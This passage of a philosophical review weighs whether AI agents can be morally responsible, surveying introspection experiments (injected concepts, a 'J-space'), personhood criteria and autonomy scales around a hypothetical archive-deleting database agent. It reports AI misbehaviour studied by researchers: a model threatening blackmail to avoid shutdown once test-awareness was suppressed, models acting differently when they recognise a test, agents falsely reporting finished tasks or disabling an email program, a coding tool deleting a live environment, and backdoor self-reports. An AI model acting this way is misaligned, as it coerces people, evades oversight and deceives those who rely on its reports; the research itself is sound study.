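The third capacity is responding to moral reasons. Suppose Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer route that would harm nobody. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short route, and be able to change his plans because of it. Semler thinks that feelings often help people do this, but that fear and self-interest can mislead them.

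Semler's account of moral understanding uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. These are reasoning abilities, and the list does not mention experience.

Carissa Véliz makes the best objection to Semler. She claims that people need some sense of what pleasure and pain are to understand pain, not that they must have felt every kind. Semler replies that personal experience contributes less than it seems to. She argues that ordinary sadness does not teach a person what depression is like, and that people know it is wrong to hurt an octopus although they cannot imagine how an octopus feels. But everyone in these examples has felt some pain, so the examples do not refute Véliz. Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative,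 but she asks defenders of a consciousness requirement to at least explain what experience adds.

Semler also considers a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no experience. Suppose the zombie harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. Semler does not see why its lack of experience should excuse it. The example is persuasive about the concept of responsibility, but it is weak evidence about what engineers can build. The zombie has every human ability by stipulation, whereas a real machine without consciousness might lack some of them. Semler expects these capacities to be difficult to build without consciousness.

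Himma's point about shame is harder to answer, because it concerns what blame is for. Semler allows that praising the zombie would be inappropriate if the purpose were to make it happy, but thinks it could still be praiseworthy. She also concedes that her argument will not convince people whose theories of responsibility centre on emotion. The zombie can be to blame if blaming someone means judging that she acted badly and owes an explanation, but blaming it makes no sense if blame also means wanting her to feel guilty. In Tigard's terms, a machine without experience might be answerable for what it did, but its accountability would depend on whether holding someone accountable has to involve making her feel something.

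### Commitments that survive pressure

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) proposes a condition that researchers could test without detecting consciousness or reading beliefs inside a machine. It holds that a responsible agent must be committed to the relevant norms. A commitment is more than a tendency to behave in a certain way, because someone who forgets to recycle can still be committed to recycling, as long as she accepts criticism and tries to do better.

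He proposes that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has a meta-reflective capacity towards that goal. The system must continue to do as well as its constraints allow when those constraints change. A constraint is any fact about the system that hinders its performance, such as a limited memory, hunger, or a misleading prompt it is processing.

For a fixed goal and environment, let s\*(C) be the best strategy available to a system with constraints C. An experimenter changes the constraints from C to C′. The system passes if it then performs as well as s\*(C′) would. Its capacity is unbounded if it passes for every possible change and bounded if it passes only for some.

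For example, a chess program that can look five moves ahead may use an excellent rule for choosing moves at that depth. If engineers let it look fifty moves ahead and it keeps the old rule when a better one is available, it fails. An experimenter can also make the conditions harder. Two vegans may behave identically in a well-stocked restaurant, but after days without food, one may eat meat and the other refuse.

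Fleig-Goldstein considers the capacity necessary because an agent that abandons a norm as soon as following it becomes difficult was never really committed to it. He considers it sufficient because an agent that persists through difficulties and takes every opportunity to improve is doing what a committed agent does.

The test can also sometimes show that one agent's commitment is stronger than another's. This is so when the constraints under which the first agent fails are a proper subset of those under which the second fails. Someone who eats meat only when starving is more committed to vegetarianism than someone who eats it when starving and also to avoid offending a host. But if one person gives in only to hunger and another only to politeness, neither is more committed than the other. The theory therefore gives a partial ordering and not a score between 0 and 1.

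Engineers could test whether the database agent is committed to keeping legally protected records by reducing its memory until it can no longer hold the full list. A committed agent would look up each record before deleting it, or stop and ask. The engineers could then set a tight deadline, or falsely tell the agent that the list is out of date. Finally, they could restore its memory and see whether it returns to the faster method.

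Such tests would reveal more than counting the agent's mistakes under normal conditions, but they require someone to know the best available strategy, which is much easier for record-keeping than for fairness or kindness. Fleig-Goldstein also claims that passing a test deductively entails a bounded commitment, but this follows only if one already accepts that the capacity is sufficient for commitment. Sceptics will reject that premise because it implies that a toaster which fetched its own bread and kept working when unplugged would be committed to toasting. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this implication and adds that weak commitments do not make something a responsible agent.

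More seriously, the system need not represent itself as the one acting. Fleig-Goldstein counts a laptop that switches to low-battery mode as engaging in meta-reflection. The database agent might likewise adapt perfectly to a smaller memory and yet, like Marta, not realise that the information it has about "agent 7" is about itself. Meta-reflective capacity may show that an agent can reliably follow a norm, but recognising a violation as its own seems to be a separate ability.

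### Revising one's own standards

Some accounts require an agent to be able to change its aims as well as its methods. In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) describes the autonomy of the Phalanx, a naval weapon that can search for, track and engage targets by itself, as merely reactive. A machine would become a moral agent only if it had what she calls reflexive autonomy, the ability to evaluate and revise the code that guides it and to act for reasons of its own.

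Erskine counts most states and many organisations as moral agents because they can deliberate, reflect on their past conduct, and change their rules as a result. She does not think moral agency requires consciousness. It does not require perfect rationality either, since people qualify despite their limited understanding and independence.

Responsibility depends on whether an agent can assess its plans and preferences and change them in light of that assessment. The ability to edit its own code is not enough, because a program might rewrite itself to run faster without considering whether its purpose was worthwhile. That ability is also unnecessary, since people revise their values without being able to redesign their brains. Hakli and Mäkelä would still ask whether the designers imposed the standards the agent uses to assess itself.

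Rousse describes the self-awareness that such revision involves. A cat that hears a tin opener may expect food, and that experience is its own in a minimal, pre-reflective sense, but the cat cannot ask whether the sound is good evidence that food is coming. A person can, and this reflective self-consciousness allows her to make up her mind instead of merely observing it. When she says "I'm going to lose my temper", she is predicting her behaviour much as a stranger might, whereas promising to stay calm commits her to doing so.

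This difference matters for self-models. Suppose the database agent can predict with 90 per cent accuracy which files it will delete. It knows a lot about itself, but if it treats its predictions like a weather forecast, it is only observing its own behaviour. To come closer to reflective self-consciousness, it would need to ask whether it should delete the files, and change its plans if the answer was no.

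Rousse turns part of this capacity into requirements for a machine. It would have to store its claims as lasting commitments, notice when new evidence conflicts with them, care about getting things right, and revise a claim because it was wrong. He thinks current language models clearly fail to meet these requirements, but Fleig-Goldstein finds limited commitments in some of them.

Rousse also points out that developers retrain models, restore earlier versions and run many copies at once. Suppose the company restores last month's version of the agent after the archive is lost. The restored agent did not delete anything, and the version that did no longer exists. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller hold that an agent can be blameworthy for an action even if it stops existing immediately afterwards, so the version that deleted the archive might still have been to blame. But it cannot explain itself,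 apologise or do better next time. An agent that recognises an action as its own at the time may therefore be unable to answer for it later.

### Habit, deliberation and blame

One clerk deletes the folder called "old" every Friday without looking inside. This Friday, a colleague has put an archive that the auditors need in the folder. Another clerk opens the folder, sees that the auditors need the archive, and deletes it anyway because sorting the files would take an hour.

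None of these philosophers thinks responsibility requires conscious deliberation, so the first clerk can be responsible even though she didn't deliberate. If asked, she could readily say that she was deleting the folder, so she has the first-person awareness that Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller require. Rousse says that people usually act without reflecting and start to reflect when something goes wrong or someone challenges them. Farina distinguishes lacking a capacity from failing to exercise it, and thinks that someone who has the capacity but doesn't exercise it may still be partly responsible.

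The second clerk deserves more blame because she knew that the auditors needed the archive and cared more about saving an hour, not because she deliberated. A third clerk might deliberate just as long and wrongly conclude, on good evidence, that the auditors had their own copy. She would probably deserve less blame than the clerk who never looked.

Some kinds of self-awareness do not come in degrees. Marta either realises that the neighbour means her or she doesn't, and a clearer realisation would not make her guiltier. Moral understanding and responsiveness to reasons can vary in degree, as can the abilities on Rousse's list. But Semler asks only whether an agent has enough of them to be responsible, and Erskine similarly argues for a modest threshold.

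Fleig-Goldstein's capacity does come in degrees, but he does not hold that more of it means more blame. He classifies failures by the constraints that caused them:

- A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse.
- A driver who misses it because she is upset about work is to blame, but her failure is forgivable because she could reasonably improve.
- A driver who misses it because she is drunk, and does the same twice more, shows that she is not competent to drive.

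Fleig-Goldstein thinks the classification depends mainly on how far the agent can change the constraint, though he allows that social convention may set the boundaries. On this view, an agent with very little capacity to change the constraint is incompetent rather than slightly blameworthy. The drunk driver should lose her licence because she is incompetent, not because she deserves to suffer. That is hard to accept if she could have stayed sober, and Fleig-Goldstein acknowledges that his account has no place for people who are competent but irredeemably blameworthy.

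The database agent could pass some of these tests and fail others:

| Version of the agent | What it can do | Whose condition it might meet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads that "agent 7" deleted the archive, but does not connect agent 7 with itself | Nobody's |
| 2 | Connects the entry with itself and starts restoring the files | Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's, if this takes more than a label |
| 3 | Also follows the retention rules with less memory and a tighter deadline | Also Fleig-Goldstein's, if its commitment is strong enough |
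| 4 | Also rejects its belief that old files are clutter, and can defend this change months later | Also Erskine's, and perhaps Rousse's |

Himma would not hold any of these versions responsible unless it was conscious, and Farina would also want a sense of ownership. Semler could hold the fourth version responsible without consciousness or a sense of ownership, provided it also understood why losing the archive would harm people.

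It is more reasonable to ask whether the fourth version of the agent is to blame than whether the first is, but this does not settle how much blame it deserves. Suppose the fourth version has a record showing that it misjudged three of the last ten unlabelled archives. If it deletes another without asking, it has ignored what it knew about itself, so it has less excuse than an agent with no such record. If it asks the manager first, the same self-knowledge has prevented the mistake.

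## Whether self-awareness can be measured in current AI systems

Suppose that after deleting the archive, the database agent writes, "I wasn't sure whether anyone still needed it." The agent might really have been unsure, or it might have learned to imitate what people write after a mistake. A score for S would have to distinguish these two cases.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes four criteria for introspective awareness. If an agent reports that it was unsure, the report must be accurate, meaning that the agent really was unsure. It must also be grounded, meaning that the agent would have written something different if it had been sure. The connection between the uncertainty and the report must be internal, which rules out an agent that infers it was unsure from reading its own hesitant log, since a colleague could do the same. Finally,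 the agent must have represented its uncertainty as a state of its own before or while writing the report, instead of merely having an impulse to write "unsure".

A model can meet the first criterion and fail the second. If its developers trained it to say that it is a transformer-based language model, it will say so correctly without inspecting anything. A score based only on correct answers would count that as self-awareness.

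### Ward's conditions for personhood

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, argues that an AI system must have agency, theory of mind and self-awareness to be a person, and that even these may not be enough. A system has agency to the extent that it adapts to many environments in pursuit of coherent goals, which makes it useful to describe the system as having beliefs and goals. It has theory of mind to the extent that it represents the beliefs and goals of others.

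Ward divides self-awareness into four capacities. A self-aware system knows facts about itself, such as details of its architecture. It can locate itself, meaning that it recognises that certain facts apply to it and acts accordingly. It can introspect, or learn about itself from internal information instead of from its training data or prompt. It can also reflect on its own aims and cause itself to change.

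Ward reviewed the experiments on language models and called the evidence "surprisingly inconclusive". Models showed some ability in the first three areas, but he knew of no test for the fourth. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to score S, because for Erskine, moral agency requires the ability to assess and revise one's own aims.

Experiments have tested narrower abilities: knowing facts about oneself, reporting internal states, recognising one's situation, and predicting one's own errors.

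### Facts and habits

Laine and colleagues, whose benchmark Ward describes, asked models questions such as "Which model are you?" The best models did better than chance but much worse than people. A model can answer such questions from memorised text, much as a person can learn about her own liver from an anatomy textbook.

Self-knowledge is harder to explain when no training text mentions what the model knows about itself. In a 2025 experiment that Ward summarises, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of high-risk decisions that never explicitly described the behaviour. The models could then say that they took risks. Some could also tell whether they had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, even when the trigger was absent. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions another of Betley's results, that a model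 trained on insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure.

The mechanism behind this may be simple. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, produced the same ability with a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest add-on that engineers can train without changing a model's original weights. Adding a single vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect. One vector might make a model more likely both to make risky choices and to use the word "risky" when asked about itself. The resulting report would be grounded, but the model could produce it without representing its own habits.

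Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the ability was specific to a domain, with independent representations for different tasks. The database agent might therefore describe its habits with duplicate records accurately but be unable to describe its habits with archives. Evaluators could not safely use a score from one kind of task to judge the agent's ability in the other.

### Planting a thought

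Researchers usually can't check a model's report about its internal state because they don't know what that state is. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, avoided this problem by creating the state himself. The company announced the work in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

In one example, he recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations while it processed text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control prompt, and used the difference as a vector for "all caps". He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether it noticed anything. The model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. The report met the criterion of internality because it came before the vector had influenced any text the model could have used to work out the answer.

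Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey used the best network layer and injection strength, and other models did so less often. Asking the model whether it notices a thought makes the test harder to pass by accident, because making a model more likely to say "shouting" does not by itself make it answer "yes". But Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence for his fourth criterion.

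Another of his experiments comes closer to what Farina and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller mean by agential self-awareness. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model's reply described the word as an accident. When he also injected a "bread" vector into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the reply treated the word as intentional.

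The model apparently checked the word against its earlier activations. This is a reasonable way to find out whether it meant to say something, but the check can be fooled, since Lindsey chose the word in both cases. If another program issued a delete command in the database agent's name, an agent with this ability might correctly deny issuing it. But an attacker who could alter the agent's activations might make it claim the command as its own.

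### How well the result holds up

The significance of a 20 per cent detection rate depends on how often the model reports a thought that isn't there. Macar and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a range of prompts. Suppose a model detects 20 per cent of injected thoughts and never raises a false alarm. In 100 trials, half of them with an injection, it will detect 10 injections and miss 40. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses a prompt with the same 50 per cent odds of an injection and makes the model choose between two answers. On such a test, this model would be right 60 times out of 100, counting the 50 trials where it correctly says no, while a model that always said no would be right 50 times. One could describe this model as barely better than chance or as completely reliable when it says yes.

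Noticing an injection is also different from knowing its content. Macar and colleagues cite Lederman and Mahowald as reporting that models can detect an anomaly but often make up what it was about. The agent might similarly notice that something about the archive was unusual and then give a false account of what it was.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) includes a control for this kind of experiment. A model reads a transcript in which a researcher asks another model about injected thoughts, then judges whether that other model received one. If the model gave the same answers about the other model as about itself, its answers would probably come from the wording of the conversation rather than introspection.

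The effect is not confined to Anthropic's models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of it in open-weight models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A document with information relevant to introspection helped the Qwen model but reduced the Llama model's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. The Llama model's weights had not changed, so a document in the prompt could halve a score for S.

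### What a model can put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began with a different question. They wanted to know which of a model's internal representations it could talk about if someone asked. For each layer ℓ of the network, they computed

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>]

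h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the vector of activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h<sub>final,t′</sub> is the vector in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> would alter h<sub>final,t′</sub>, and E is an average over positions and a thousand prompts. Since the model turns its last-layer vectors into scores for possible words, researchers can use J<sub>ℓ</sub> to translate activations from an earlier layer into a list of words that the model is disposed to produce now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates the words the model could produce in general from those it happens to be about to produce.

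Gurnee and colleagues call the representations they find this way the J-space. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the J-space just before the model answered. When they replaced the "Soccer" vector with the one for "Rugby", its answer was "Rugby".

They then split the representations of many concepts into the part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest. So most of a concept's representation contributes little to the model's ability to report it.

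This matters for self-reports because a model can act on information that it reports wrongly. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and changed "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The database agent might likewise delete an archive because of one representation but explain the deletion using another.

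People's self-reports are not reliable either. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects invited responses to the study. In one, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point to "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice a mismatch between what they chose and what they got. We still hold people responsible for their choices, so mistakes in self-reports cannot be enough to exempt a machine from responsibility. A more reasonable standard would compare the number and kind of its mistakes with ours.

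### Access and experience

Gurnee and colleagues relate their findings to global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when a small shared store broadcasts it to many specialised systems in the brain. They argue that the J-space plays a similar role. Their claim is about access consciousness, which Semler's imaginary robot has without any experience. They take no position on whether the model has phenomenal consciousness, and their experiments cannot settle that question without a further premise about how access relates to experience.

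Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, supply such a premise. They hold that to be conscious of information is simply for it to enter the workspace. Even so, they stress that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and that it probably lacks any sense of a continuous self.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness so far from research on the internal workings of language models. But they remain highly uncertain whether the models experience anything. Scientists developed global workspace theory to explain how conscious states in humans differ from unconscious ones, so it can leave out anything the two have in common, such as occurring in a living brain. If experience requires living cells, a language model could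 have a global workspace without experiencing anything.

Butlin and colleagues also question whether the representations in the J-space form a single stream or are just a collection that models can access in various ways. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, replicated the core findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory, but says the paper did not change his mind much about consciousness.

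How much this matters for responsibility depends on the theory. Semler requires only that a moral agent's mental states be access-conscious, so the J-space is evidence that a language model could meet that requirement. Himma requires experience, which the J-space would not be enough to establish.

### Recognising the situation

Ward describes an AI system that knows certain systems should send their users regular updates, but sends none because it does not know that it is one of them. Marta similarly did not realise that her neighbour was talking about her. Because recognising its own situation affects how a system behaves, researchers can look for signs of this recognition in its behaviour without asking it anything.

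Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The model never threatened to blackmail him, but its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" before it wrote anything. When researchers suppressed the representations associated with being in a test, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

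Anthropic infers that the model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. The intervention could also have disturbed something else. Nanda warns that errors in the method are likely to matter more when researchers alter activations than when they only read them. But if Anthropic is right, a model's awareness of its situation can distort the results of other tests. For example, an agent that asks permission before every deletion in the laboratory may do so partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

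### Predicting errors

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models were well calibrated when they judged their own answers. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives each of a set of answers an 80 per cent chance of being right, about 80 per cent of them are right. The team also trained several models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question.

A system can be well calibrated and still be unable to distinguish its correct judgements from its mistaken ones. Suppose two versions of the database agent each judge ten unlabelled archives and get three wrong. The first gives every judgement a 70 per cent chance of being right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages give it no way to pick out the three archives it should ask the manager about. The second gives 90 per cent to the seven correct judgements and 20 per cent to the three mistaken ones.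 Its percentages are slightly off, but it can use them to ask about the three archives it misjudged.

Neither version necessarily introspects, because an ordinary program could learn from the logs which archives the agent tends to misjudge. Binder and colleagues tested whether models know more about their own behaviour than an observer could learn. According to Macar and colleagues, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an observer can't learn from its past behaviour. A warning would be equally useful for preventing deletions whether it came from the agent or from a program that watches it.

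### Four abilities that come apart

These abilities do not amount to a single quantity that each experiment measures in its own way. A model can have one of them and lack a closely related one:

| What a system can do | What it may still be unable to do |
|---|---|
| State facts about systems of its kind | Recognise that the facts apply to it |
| Report a concept in its activations | Tell whether the concept came from its own processing |
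| Recognise a test and adjust to it | Say so in its answer |
| Predict which answers it will get right | Describe how it arrives at them |

The second row describes the "bread" experiment. The last row combines Kadavath's result with earlier Anthropic work that Dehaene and Naccache cite. When researchers asked a model how it had added two numbers, its explanation had little to do with the method it had used.

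Even different forms of introspection seem to rely on different mechanisms. Lindsey found that two of the abilities he tested in Opus 4 and 4.1 were most sensitive to changes about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas recognising an inserted word depended on an earlier layer. The four abilities might still tend to improve together as models become more capable, since his most capable models generally did best. But these studies used different models and tasks, so they do not show how well a model's result on one test predicts its result on another.

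### What the tests might be measuring instead

Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce convincing introspective language whether or not they introspect. For example, Gurnee and colleagues wrote the opening of a model's answer, in which it claimed to have detected an injected thought, although they had not injected one. The most likely next word was "elephant", perhaps because people often use elephants as an example of something one can't help thinking about.

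"Elephant" had also been prominent in the J-space while the model was reading the question. So although the answer was false as a report of an injected thought, it did correspond to something in the model's activations, which a test that marked answers only as right or wrong would miss.

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, also changes what a model says about itself. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in Lindsey's exercises, and variants trained not to refuse did better. A low score could therefore reflect reluctance. Macar and colleagues found that detection was strongest when models played the assistant, and concluded that post-training largely brings out the ability.

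However, training a model to describe itself in a certain way can change how it behaves. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. The model then behaved less dishonestly even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space during the tasks. So if a developer trains the database agent to say that it always checks for retention notes, the agent may start checking more often. The developer has to watch what it does with archives to find out.

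### Weights, instance or persona

Researchers also have to decide which entity a test result describes. Ward asks which entity would be the person if a model such as GPT-4 met his conditions. Each running copy of its weights might be a separate person, or all the copies might be the same person, and it is unclear how slightly fine-tuning one copy would affect the answer. Butlin and colleagues raise a similar question about consciousness. Each pass through the network, which produces a single token, might be a separate conscious experience, or a whole conversation might form one stream of experience.

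The character that a model plays is another candidate. Gurnee and colleagues found a J-space in a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, but the J-space did not seem to reflect any particular point of view. Later training added the assistant's perspective. When the trained model played a different character, words such as "fictional" appeared in its J-space at the start of its turns, as if it were tracking the difference. A test of self-awareness might therefore give different results for the assistant and for another character that the same model plays.

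Suppose the company runs three copies of its agent, and one deletes the archive while the other two delete nothing. Before buying the agent, the company tested the model with a short prompt. The copy that deleted the archive had the same weights as the tested model, but it had wider permissions, different instructions and six hours of earlier work in its context. The test result is evidence of how copies of the model tend to behave, but it does not show what this copy represented about itself when it issued the command.

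### Which ability matters for the deletion

Knowing facts about itself is the kind of self-awareness that matters least to an AI system's responsibility. An agent that can give its version number and training date is no more to blame for losing an archive than one that can't.

Whether the agent recognises its situation matters more because it affects what the agent knew. If the agent mistook the live database for a test copy, it did not know it was destroying the company's records. That would excuse the agent, if it can be responsible at all. The people who made the two databases look alike would have to account for the similarity.

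The agent's ability to predict its own errors has the clearest practical use. If the agent can tell which archives it is likely to misjudge, the company can reasonably make asking about those archives part of its role. This supports role responsibility, but it does not justify blaming the agent, because a system can predict its mistakes without understanding why they matter.

Whether the agent can answer for the deletion afterwards depends partly on whether it can report its internal states, which the company's engineers could test directly. Suppose they find two internal states that each lead the agent to delete the archive, one representing it as a duplicate and the other as out of date. They switch on one at a time and ask the agent why it deleted the archive. If its explanation changes with the state, and it could not have inferred the answer from its own log, the explanation probably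 reflects the state that caused the deletion. If it mentions a duplicate every time, it is giving the same excuse regardless of the cause. Even an accurate explanation would not show whether the agent understood that losing the archive would harm anyone.

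## Whether autonomy can be measured and combined with self-awareness in one score

Autonomy looks easier to measure than self-awareness. An administrator can open a settings file to see what the database agent is allowed to do, but no file lists what the agent represents about itself. However, the settings show only permissions, which can differ from what the agent is able to do and from what it did when it deleted the archive.

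### Permission, ability and conduct

Permitted autonomy is the range of things an agent may do without asking anyone. Capable autonomy is what it could do without help if allowed. Exercised autonomy is how much it decides for itself in a particular act. For example, a manager might tell an agent on Tuesday to delete a particular archive. On Wednesday, the agent chooses an archive itself and deletes it. Its permissions and abilities are the same on both days, but it exercises almost no autonomy on Tuesday and a good deal on Wednesday.

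In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. A very capable agent therefore has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it can still be autonomous if it is designed to run all day without supervision.

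*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether a deletion can be undone depends on the deletion itself, not on whether the company has set up the agent to require a person's approval. Two database agents with identical approval rules can therefore pose very different risks if only one has backups.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) says that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests and that these tests are insufficient. Feng and colleagues propose instead to set an agent's level of autonomy by how much help it needs to succeed at a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a person gives it a little help, such as approving or rejecting its proposals, and then more help in each later round until it reaches the threshold.

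The result depends on the success threshold T. Suppose the database agent handles 85 per cent of test archives correctly alone and 95 per cent when a manager can veto its choices. If T is 80 per cent, the agent belongs at the highest of the five levels, where the user only observes; if T is 90 per cent, it belongs one level lower. The level also reflects the agent's ability as well as its design, because it is based on the least help the agent needs.

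Investigators have to use records of an act to reconstruct how much autonomy a system exercised, because settings and tests don't reveal it. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding tool Kiro caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025. An engineer had assigned Kiro to fix a defect, and it deleted and rebuilt the live environment. Amazon attributed the outage to user error because the engineer's permissions had been too broad. Those permissions explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to fix the defect that way. A single number for its autonomy would not distinguish what it was able to do from what it chose to do.

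### From operational to moral autonomy

A common objection to scaling proposals is that they use "autonomy" in two senses. The reasoning they rely on goes roughly like this:

1. The more autonomous an agent is, the more responsible it is for what it does.
2. The database agent is highly autonomous.
3. The database agent is therefore highly responsible for what it does.

The first premise is plausible if "autonomy" means moral autonomy, since someone who acts on principles she has examined and accepted has fewer excuses. The second premise is true only if the word means operational autonomy. The conclusion does not follow, because no single meaning of "autonomy" makes both premises true.

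Medsker and Virmani call this a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for attributing to something a property it could not have. They compare it to asking whether one number is heavier than another. They are mainly concerned that, after an accident, a company can attribute the loss to its system's "autonomous behaviour" and seem to have explained it without identifying the people who set the permissions and approved the deployment.

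Calling it a category mistake may go too far. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, place both kinds of autonomy on one spectrum. It starts with machines that operate without real-time human input, such as self-driving cars, and ends with the full autonomy of some mature humans. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, presents a similar idea from the philosopher Margaret Boden, who thinks an agent is more autonomous:

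- the more its own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour
- the more those mechanisms emerged within the agent instead of coming from an outside design
- the more it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them

If Boden is right, a machine can have some of what makes people autonomous, so calling it autonomous is not a category mistake. But the argument still fails, because wider permissions do not increase an agent's autonomy on any of Boden's three dimensions. An agent that learns from its work becomes more autonomous on the first dimension but not necessarily on the third, which is closest to moral autonomy. Wheeler thinks Boden's account leaves out a requirement of full autonomy, that an agent form its own life-plan and revise it in the light of evidence.

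Someone proposing a scale could avoid the ambiguity by using A to mean moral autonomy throughout. Self-awareness would then be part of A. Formosa and colleagues hold that a fully autonomous agent must be able to examine and revise its values, and that this requires some awareness of itself as a distinct agent. If A means operational autonomy instead, the first premise needs a separate defence. Even then, some scales of operational autonomy include self-awareness at their higher levels.

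### Mirsky's six levels

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, extended the well-known levels of driving automation to AI agents in general:

| Level | What the agent does | Mirsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Follows a fixed routine | A factory arm that carries on even if a part is missing |
| L1 | Supports what a person is doing | A grammar checker that suggests corrections |
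| L2 | Handles well-defined sub-tasks | A robot vacuum that needs help with new obstacles |
| L3 | Works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand control to a person | A surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
| L4 | Works alone continuously, though people can override it | A warehouse robot in a fenced area |
| L5 | Works alone in all conditions | A digital agronomist that runs a farm and revises its long-term strategy |

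Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, including Mirsky, applied this scale in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) to agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. They gave the agents email accounts, lasting memory, access to a chat server, and nearly unrestricted use of a computer, including the ability to edit their own instructions. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them fail.

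They often succeeded. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that it was supposed to keep secret, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the information was gone. In several other cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not.

Shapira and colleagues placed the agents at L2. The agents could send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, but they lacked the self-model needed to recognise reliably when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. To reach L3, an agent has to monitor its own limits and hand over control before it gets stuck.

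The agents also used much less autonomy than they were allowed. They could have scheduled their own work and pursued a goal over several days, but they rarely did. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Unreliable scheduling software may be part of the reason, but the pattern continued after the researchers fixed the software. These agents would have scored near the top of an autonomy scale based on permissions but near the bottom of one based on conduct.

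The evidence supports L2 better than it supports the explanation. An agent that disables its email program may have no model of its limits, or it may know that it can't delete an email but be bad at judging what to do about it. The agents also passed some suspicious messages on to their owners, so they had some ability to defer. Shapira and colleagues take no position on whether the agents were moral agents, and they use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions.

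### Counting the self-model twice

Mirsky's own definition of L3 does not mention a self-model. Her surgical robot could follow a rule to stop whenever a sensor detects more than a certain amount of blood. Such a rule works for dangers the designers expected. But to recognise that an unfamiliar task is too difficult, an agent needs some representation of what it can do, which Shapira and colleagues found missing.

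If L3 requires a self-model, any formula that combines S with Mirsky's levels counts the self-model twice. Suppose the database agent starts at S = 1 and A = 2. Engineers then train it to recognise archives it is likely to misjudge and pass them to the manager. This raises its self-awareness to 2 and its autonomy to L3. The sum rises from 3 to 5 and the product from 2 to 6, although the agent has gained only one ability. If that ability counted only towards S, the product would rise to 4.

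The agent also does less by itself, because the manager now decides about the difficult archives. One could avoid double counting by defining A as the share of decisions an agent makes without a person, but then learning to ask for help would lower the agent's autonomy. If S rises from 1 to 2 while the share of cases the agent decides alone falls from 100 to 80 per cent, the product rises only from 1 to 1.6.

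### What METR's time horizon measures

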